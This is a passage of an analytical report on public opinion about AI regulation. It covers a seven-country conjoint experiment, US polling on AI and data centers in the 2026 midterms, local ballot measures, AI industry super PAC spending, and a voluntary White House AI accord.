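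| Who develops it, and level | Safety package | Innovation package | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, national | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| Government, international | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Tech firms, national | 52% | 36% | 16 points |
| Tech firms, international | 58% | 42% | 16 points |

If all four rows are equally common, each has a weight of one quarter, and the effect of safety is (14 + 10 + 16 + 16) / 4 = 14 points. By the same method, switching from government to tech firms changes the four matching pairs by −6, −2, −8 and −8 points, an average of −6. Switching from national to international adds 2, 6, 6 and 6 points, an average of 5.

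Lundgren and Tallberg showed each version of each feature half the time. If three-quarters of the packages had instead been international rules developed by governments, the same percentages would give a safety effect of only about 11 points.

### How much weight safety carried

These are the real estimates for all seven countries together:

| Change in the package | Effect on choice | Margin of error | Effect on the 1–7 rating |
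|---|---|---|---|
| From innovation to safety | +12.5 points | 0.9 | +0.22 |
| From government to tech firms | −2.9 points | 0.9 | −0.07 |
| From national to international | +2.9 points | 0.8 | +0.06 |

Safety mattered more than four times as much as either of the other features. The researchers found little sign that the features affect each other, so it is reasonable to add their effects. The least popular safety package (tech firms, national) would then win about 53% of its contests and the most popular innovation package (government, international) about 47%. On average, people would give up their preferences on both other features to get a proposal aimed at safety, which Fox's question could not have shown.

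The 12.5-point effect is much smaller than Fox's gap of 61 points, partly because of how the survey software paired the packages. It never paired two identical packages, so each one had seven possible opponents, four of which had the other objective. In the remaining three-sevenths of contests, both packages aimed at safety or both aimed at innovation, so the objective couldn't decide the outcome. Even if everyone had chosen safety whenever they could, the effect would have been only four-sevenths, or 57 points. Dividing 12.5 by four-sevenths gives 22, which means respondents chose safety over innovation by about 61% to 39% when the two were paired.

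For the United States alone, where the effect was 16.8 points, the same calculation gives a split of about 65% to 35%, still much closer than Fox's. Respondents in the experiment had two other features to weigh, and the innovation packages included no warning of "risks to the public". Some respondents were also answering without paying much attention. People chose the proposal on the left 56% of the time, though its features were no better on average than those of the proposal on the right.

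*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) sets out a further limitation of the AMCE. Because the AMCE combines how many people prefer something with how much they care about it, it can point the opposite way from the majority's preference. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer safety, but only use it to break a tie when two packages are otherwise the same. The other 40 choose innovation whenever they can. For the 60, safety decides one contest in seven, which raises a package's chances by 14 points. For the 40, innovation decides four in seven, so aiming at safety lowers a package's chances by 57 points. The average effect of safety is then about −14 points, although most people prefer it.

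A positive effect therefore doesn't prove that a majority prefers safety. Fox's question measured the share of Americans who do, and its results, like the experiment's, favor safety. The experiment doesn't measure that share in the other six countries.

### Work, policing and war

The safety effect was 12.1 points for AI in the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the effects are hard to tell apart. The similarity is surprising because only the text on warfare mentioned weapons that can operate "with limited or no human oversight". Either respondents applied a general view of AI to all three areas, or they settled on a rule early in the survey and stuck to it.

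The other features varied more between areas. In the workplace, people hardly cared whether governments or tech firms developed the rules (a difference of 0.6 points, well within the margin of error), but they favored government by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg's explanation for the workplace result is that firms run the AI there. People preferred international rules by 5.0 points for warfare and about 2 for each of the other areas, which makes sense because a country can't limit its enemies' weapons with a national law.

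The preference for government is less robust than it looks, however, because it depended on the order in which people considered the areas. Compared with the first area, it was 4.0 points stronger in the second and 2.9 points stronger in the third. Since the average was 2.9 points, it must have been only about half a point in the first. People seem to have developed most of it while taking the survey. The safety effect was already about 12 points in the first area and didn't depend significantly on the order.

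### Differences between countries

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Tech firms instead of government | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4 (not significant) |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0 (not significant) | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0 (not significant) | −1.6 (not significant) | +5.4 |
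| China | +1.3 (not significant) | −10.5 | −4.0 |

The large overall effect comes mainly from five countries. In India and China, the effect of safety was small enough that it could be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg report this only for China in their main text, but India's figure of 3.0 has a margin of error of 3.2, and their supplement confirms that it isn't significant either. Both effects are significant without the survey weights.

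Only 5% of the Indian respondents had little education, so some of them are weighted as heavily as 17 average respondents. By a standard approximation, with weights this uneven, 2,060 interviews give about as much information as 300 equally weighted ones. India's true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to 6 points. China's weights are much more even, and its effect is unlikely to be above 3 points.

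Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation. Before the experiment, they averaged 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, the highest of the seven countries, while India had the lowest average (4.8). In the experiment, who would develop the rules mattered about eight times as much to Chinese respondents as the rules' objective. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India value technology-driven growth more. Another possibility is that many Chinese respondents expected their government to take care of safety whatever a proposal's stated purpose, which would make the objective nearly irrelevant to them.

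In the United States, the level of regulation had almost no effect. This fits Fox's poll, in which 51% of voters wanted the country to coordinate AI regulations with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. But Balara reports that 6 in 10 Democrats favored coordination and 6 in 10 Republicans favored acting alone. Opposing preferences probably also cancel out in the experiment, and an American politician would be wrong to treat the issue as unimportant to voters.

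Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that regulation is out of step with public opinion, above all in the United States. They liken US policy to the least popular package, which aims at innovation, lets tech firms make the rules, and is national in scope. That package would win about 41% of its contests overall and 40% among Americans. The comparison with real policy is crude, because governments that promote AI innovation normally say they want safety too. People also preferred other proposals without opposing this one on average, since they gave it a mean rating of about 4.5, slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

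### Who cared most about safety

People put more weight on safety if they saw AI mainly as a risk rather than an opportunity, found its consequences unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. Left-right ideology made little difference. The researchers measured it with questions about incomes, ownership of industry and the government's responsibilities.

The safety effect was 8.5 points smaller among "elite" respondents, meaning those with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, than among people with none of the three. These 1,632 elite respondents also preferred government to tech firms by 8.6 points more than the others did. Some of the difference in the safety effect may reflect differences between countries, because the comparison pools all seven. India and China had by far the largest shares of respondents with high incomes and the largest shares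 with high education, and safety had little effect in those two countries at any level of society. The result therefore does not establish that policymakers, who mostly come from the elite group, are less cautious than the people they govern.

### What "safety" meant

The proposals didn't define "people's safety against AI harms", so respondents had to rely on the introduction to each area. For the workplace, the only harms it mentioned were job losses and disrupted labor markets. For policing, they were bias, over-policing and violations of privacy, and for warfare they included arms races and breaches of the laws of war. Someone who chose safety in all nine pairs may therefore have wanted to protect jobs in the three workplace pairs. The experiment can't distinguish support for human control from support for protecting workers, which tied in AP-NORC's September poll.

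The wording may also have favored safety, because the safety option mentioned people and the innovation option mentioned only technology. A proposal "to strengthen patients' access to new AI treatments" would have competed better with safety. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to prevent this problem by describing concrete benefits in each introduction, but respondents could easily have forgotten them by the third pair.

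Support for innovation seems to depend heavily on what it is weighed against. In a survey for Google in 21 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that people preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects. Google had an interest in that result, and industries attract less sympathy than people do. Still, both findings can be true of the same person, who might welcome AI replacing an old business model but not want it to hurt anyone.

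### Hypothetical proposals and online panels

Respondents judged three short phrases, which the researchers deliberately presented without a party, company or campaign attached so that they could vary one feature at a time. In a real debate, voters would also hear that a rule was expensive, or that a politician they disliked had written it. Because none of the three features was a price or a delay, the experiment shows how much safety matters compared with who makes the rules and at what level, but not how much money or time people would give up for it.

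The samples came from opt-in panels, and weighting may not correct their biases, especially in India and South Africa, where very few people with less education took part.

Thirty-nine percent of respondents also failed an attention check, a question about news sources whose text told people to ignore it and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Failure rates ranged from 29% in South Africa to 53% in India. The test was strict, and someone who missed the instruction might still have read the proposals carefully. When the researchers kept only the 8,631 people who passed, the effects were slightly larger. Inattention could help explain India's weak result. If everyone who failed there had chosen at random, the effect among the rest would be about 6 points, still below Brazil's. Inattention can't explain China's weak result, because 69% of Chinese respondents passed, more than in any country except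 South Africa.

It is harder to judge whether people in China answered candidly. They read in the consent text that the survey was about AI regulation and came from two Swedish universities, and some may have wondered who else would see their answers. A conjoint experiment offers some cover, because someone who picks a package developed by tech firms can say they liked its objective. But "government authorities" and the national level were clearly the safer choices for anyone who felt nervous, and those are the two features on which Chinese respondents had clear preferences, so both effects could be exaggerated. It is less obvious how caution would have distorted the choice between safety and innovation, since preferring either implies no criticism of the government. Fear could still have shrunk that effect indirectly, by making people choose mainly based on who would develop the rules.

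### Excited and nervous at once

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth in a yearly series, found a similar divide across 32 countries. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous. Lundgren and Tallberg's safety effect was likewise largest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and smallest in Brazil, India and China. Ipsos measured feelings and the experiment measured views on regulation, so the match makes it less likely that the country differences come only from how the experiment presented its proposals. However, both results relate to a general optimism about AI, and neither shows whether people in the more excited countries would resist a particular safety rule.

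Across all 32 countries, Ipsos found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal, and that the same people often felt both. This may be why respondents in the experiment rated even innovation packages favorably on average. Someone who felt both could sincerely support either kind of proposal, and would show a preference for safety only when they had to choose. Ipsos also reports that attitudes have barely moved since a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared. If preferences about regulation are equally stable, the experiment's results from December 2025 may still hold a year later, although respondents answered before the AI break-ins of summer 2026.

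## Whether AI changes votes

Even the most serious fears about AI may have little effect on how people vote. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a national poll of 3,008 registered voters that the online magazine The Argument ran from May 29 to June 3, 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

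That leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and also made AI a priority. So roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these rates imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on how high people ranked AI. About two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly didn't think extinction was likely, so they presumably had another reason, such as concern about jobs.

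The "don't care" in the title goes too far, because a person can care a lot about a danger and still rank it third. They may also think it is decades away, or that no politician could prevent it. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Jain cites abortion as a precedent. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 showed the decision would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority.

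### AI alone and AI among other issues

A question about AI alone lets voters rate it as important without weighing it against other issues, as they must when choosing from a list. Suppose all 100 voters in a town rank prices first, health care second and AI third. All 100 might say AI is important to them, but if a pollster asks for their top two issues, none of them will name AI.

Even an issue that ranks high on the list may not change votes. The voter also has to see a difference between the candidates on AI, and that difference has to outweigh whatever attracts them to the other candidate. Many people who name AI as a top issue may already support the candidate who agrees with them. But a small group can decide a close race. Each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so if 2% of voters switch in the same direction, the margin moves by four points.

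Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of American voters in a survey for the Rainey Center, a think tank, called it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. That is much higher than The Argument's 6%, but the two figures are compatible. If both describe the same electorate, at least 75% of voters want candidates to have a plan but don't put AI in their top two.

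The Rainey Center's question was also easy to agree with. It combined regulation with job protection, a more familiar concern. It also didn't specify what the plan should include, so someone who wants fewer rules for AI companies could sincerely call a clear plan essential.

The format of a question can affect how many people say an issue influenced their vote. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) reports an experiment in which the polling company TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October 2026 and randomly split them into two halves. TrueDot asked one half how much their vote depended on candidates' positions on data centers, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote.

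For two simple random samples of this size, the margin of error on the 24-point difference would be about 4 points, so the wording almost certainly caused most of the difference. OpenAI paid for the survey and had reason to welcome the lower figure because it needs data centers, but a sponsor can't easily bias a comparison between random halves that answered in the same week. The true share could still be above 33%, since voters who were only partly influenced may have answered no to a yes-or-no question.

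The experiment also casts doubt on an earlier result. In a May poll for the Napolitan News Service (2026), RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters how important candidates' views on data centers would be to their vote. Twenty-six percent said very important and 45% said somewhat important. If the pollster had first asked whether data centers would affect their vote at all, many in the second group might have said no.

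### Which party voters prefer on AI

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19, most of them the same people. It asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

| "Too little" regulation | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 65% | 68% |
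| Democrats | 77% | 80% |
| Republicans | 53% | 58% |

The party gap was 24 points in the first survey and 22 in the second. Those gaps are small only when compared with others in American politics, but a majority of each party gave the same answer in both surveys.

In the first survey, Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), while the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. More people expected no difference between Harris and Trump on AI regulation (24%) than in any other area.

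Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that either party could gain. In his view, people in both parties are concerned about AI and waiting to see what politicians will do, so they will reward whichever party convinces them it has the right approach.

An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted from February 27 to March 3, also suggests that neither party had an advantage on AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 20% thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% thought Democrats would, while 33% thought neither party was good enough and 24% saw little difference. More than half of voters therefore had no preference between the parties on AI. When AP-NORC asked about trust on AI in September, the parties were still within two points of each other.

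Levendusky's argument depends on how much AI matters to people when they vote, though. A party could win over most undecided voters on AI and still gain very few votes if those people vote based on prices. The party's opponents could also copy its position. And the 65-point gap suggests that many people answer questions about AI policy based on how they feel about the politicians named.

Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes the main finding of a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on October 7. Most voters thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and they wanted the government to write new regulations. A voter unhappy with both has no obvious way to express that by choosing between a Republican and a Democrat.

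### What voters said in November

When pollsters asked about AI in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, they mostly asked about data centers, the part of the industry that had caused the most local conflict. Their results seem far apart. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that only 3% of voters in an NBC News poll the month before named AI data centers as the country's most important issue. In NBC's exit poll on Election Day, 56% said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice of candidate for Congress.

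| Poll | What voters considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election, from Mills | What drove their vote | AI 1%, last on the list |
| NBC News, October, from Reason | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centers 3% |
| TrueDot for OpenAI, October, from Lundry | Most important issue in their vote, out of 15 | Data centers 3%, in 14th place |
| AP Voter Poll, November, from Lundry | How important AI data centers were to their vote | About 1 in 4 "crucial" |
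| NBC News exit poll, from Lundry | How much AI and data centers affected their vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major factor |

The AP Voter Poll is a survey of more than 100,000 voters, according to AP's *Young voters led a sharp shift toward Democrats in the 2026 midterms* (2026). About 1 in 4 answered "crucial", close to the 23% who gave that answer in NBC's exit poll. NBC's 56% is higher because it also includes people who gave other answers.

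These results differ from the 1% and 3% results because NBC's voters could call any number of issues a crucial or major factor. 90% said this of government corruption, 89% of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran and 73% of immigration enforcement. With AI and data centers included, the figures total 382%, so the average voter considered almost four of these five issues a crucial or major factor. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that when AP asked for the single most important issue, about 4 in 10 chose the economy and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy.

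Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports building data centers, argues that lists of voters' top issues understate the importance of data centers. Voters' main worry about data centers is the price of electricity, and the most common top issue in NBC's October poll was the cost of living. Some people who chose it may have been thinking of a power bill they blamed on a data center. This objection is fair and could apply to AI more broadly, since someone who names jobs as their top issue may be afraid of losing theirs to AI. It is less convincing for human control of AI, which isn't part of any other common issue.

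The Cygnal result comes from *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), an account of a *Newsweek* webinar. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at the webinar that AI ranked last among the options. But when his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, voters placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. These two answers are compatible, as the Rainey Center's and The Argument's are, because people can want the winner to act on an issue that didn't influence their vote.

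Summer news about AI agents breaking into companies' systems doesn't seem to have made AI a top voting issue. The Argument's 6% result came before the break-ins, and the results of 1% to 3% came after them. The difference doesn't establish a decline, because The Argument let voters name two issues and two of the later polls asked only about data centers. But if the break-ins had been the kind of crisis Yank-Jacobs had in mind, the later figures would probably have been higher.

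### Local votes on data centers

Voters in ten states also decided local measures on data centers. Lundry, who built a website to track them, counted 47. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them and took 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes overall. In a narrower count by the election website Ballotpedia, cited by Mills, opponents of development won 40 of 41.

In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn the city council's rezoning of about 546 acres for data centers, even though the developer's deal had reportedly fallen apart over the summer.

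These results show how people vote when data centers are the only question and nobody has to abandon their party. They come from places where a dispute had already put a measure on the ballot, so 73% is not an estimate of national opinion. But exit polls found similar opposition across the country. In the CBS News exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. NBC's exit poll also found 76%, but American networks have usually shared their exit-poll interviews, so the two results may not be independent.

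People can oppose a nearby data center without opposing AI or wanting it under control. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. If people mainly objected to AI, the location should have mattered much less. In TrueDot's survey, 23% of voters gave higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, while 15% gave harms from AI.

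The two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys provide further evidence that these are separate opinions. Between late winter and early summer, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance, and the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country didn't rise. The answers of the 1,241 people who took both surveys changed in much the same way, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the result.

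Still, some opposition to data centers comes from wider worries about AI and the companies behind it. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centers "a convenient proxy for major debates regarding the future". In Buchanan's focus groups, people described them as "soulless" and wondered whether they would lead to more surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the *Newsweek* webinar that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about one specific thing AI had done. In TrueDot's survey, 28% of voters said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23% for data centers themselves. This is a kind of demand for control, but giving people a say over what gets built in their town could satisfy it without affecting the most advanced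 AI systems.

The wording of the local measures mattered too. Lundry found that restrictions averaged 76% support in the 38 measures that mentioned data centers by name and 64% in the nine that didn't. Five measures only set up a procedure, such as a public vote on large developments, and averaged 51% support. Required testing of AI models is also a procedure, so it might lose some support in a real vote if the ballot described it in dry legal language, though five local measures that weren't about AI are weak evidence for this.

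### Candidates who ran against data centers

Several candidates who campaigned against data centers won important races. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after running ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centers. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, reports that newly elected Democratic governors in Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all promised moratoriums on data center construction. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, had held a rally in front of a data center site that OpenAI and Oracle were developing (Keith, 2026, *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*).

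If only 2.5% of voters switched sides, that would produce a five-point margin like Brown's. An issue that 3% of voters put first could in principle cause that, but only if nearly all of them switched because of it, and some must have been Democrats already.

Democrats were also doing well almost everywhere for other reasons. Trump was unpopular, and AP found that Democrats had won back many of the groups that moved toward him in 2024, with young voters leading the shift. Young people are especially negative about AI, which may have affected their votes, but they could equally have been voting on prices or on Trump himself.

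Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The message may have failed, campaigns may have used it mainly in races that were already difficult, or it may no longer have distinguished them from Republicans who had also turned against data centers. According to Mamo, both Abbott, who lost, and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, who won, became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached.

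CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of a local data center voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one and still mainly voted for Republicans, so opposition alone was not enough to make most of them switch.

Democrats may have gained the kind of advantage that Levendusky described, though on data centers rather than AI as a whole. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) describes a Hart Research survey in which Democrats led by 21 points on AI data centers among battleground voters. The advocacy group Climate Power commissioned the survey and had an interest in the result. Democrats might also have led on many issues in such a good year for them.

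### Money from the AI industry

The AI industry tried to influence the election mainly through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but can't give money to candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. Its supporters include Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network, favors AI regulation.

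Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), written for The Intercept, analyzes the two networks' spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York state legislature. He lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress in June.

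Bores's defeat doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation, because it was one primary in one district and super PACs often attack a candidate on whatever subject works best. Bores said the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

The general election was an even weaker test, because only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. According to the headline of Sledge's article, the lobby changed tactics because it learned that "everyone hates AI". If so, the group's strategists took the public's hostility seriously, even though few voters named AI as their top issue.

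Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans without that backing were also losing, so a fair test would compare similar candidates with and without the money.

Larger figures in the news include spending by the cryptocurrency industry. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, spending $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of the $250 million to crypto, leaving about $80 million for AI. The most expensive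 defeat was the crypto industry's campaign against Brown in Ohio, so the losses are poor evidence about AI.

The industry's approach may also be unpopular with voters. In the Rainey Center's survey, 54% of voters said tech executives should stay out of politics entirely, and 15% disagreed.

### Required standards and a voluntary accord

On September 29, five weeks before the election, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

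The public wanted something stronger than the Accord. In June, likely voters preferred required government review to voluntary review by about three to one, and a Quinnipiac poll released the day after the signing found that 86% supported required independent standards. The Accord's outside auditors provide some independence, but the companies hire them, and a company that breaks a voluntary commitment doesn't break the law.

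The Reuters/Ipsos poll was published eight days after the signing and found that most voters still wanted the government to write new regulations. Some respondents may not have heard of the Accord, so the result doesn't show that they judged it inadequate. A pollster could test this by describing the commitments and asking whether respondents would still want a law.

AI's low priority among voters helps explain how Trump could choose voluntary commitments when so many people preferred binding rules. People who want such rules but vote based on prices put little pressure on him to provide them. He also had his own reasons, including competition with China.

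He probably didn't risk much with his strongest supporters, either. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC report from October in which nearly 55% of people who identified with Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations. Twenty-seven percent preferred a pause. More of them opposed a data center within ten miles of their home (40%) than supported one (29%), so they too could favor AI development without wanting a data center nearby. But the option most of them chose assumed that Congress was working on regulations, so they might not accept voluntary commitments instead.
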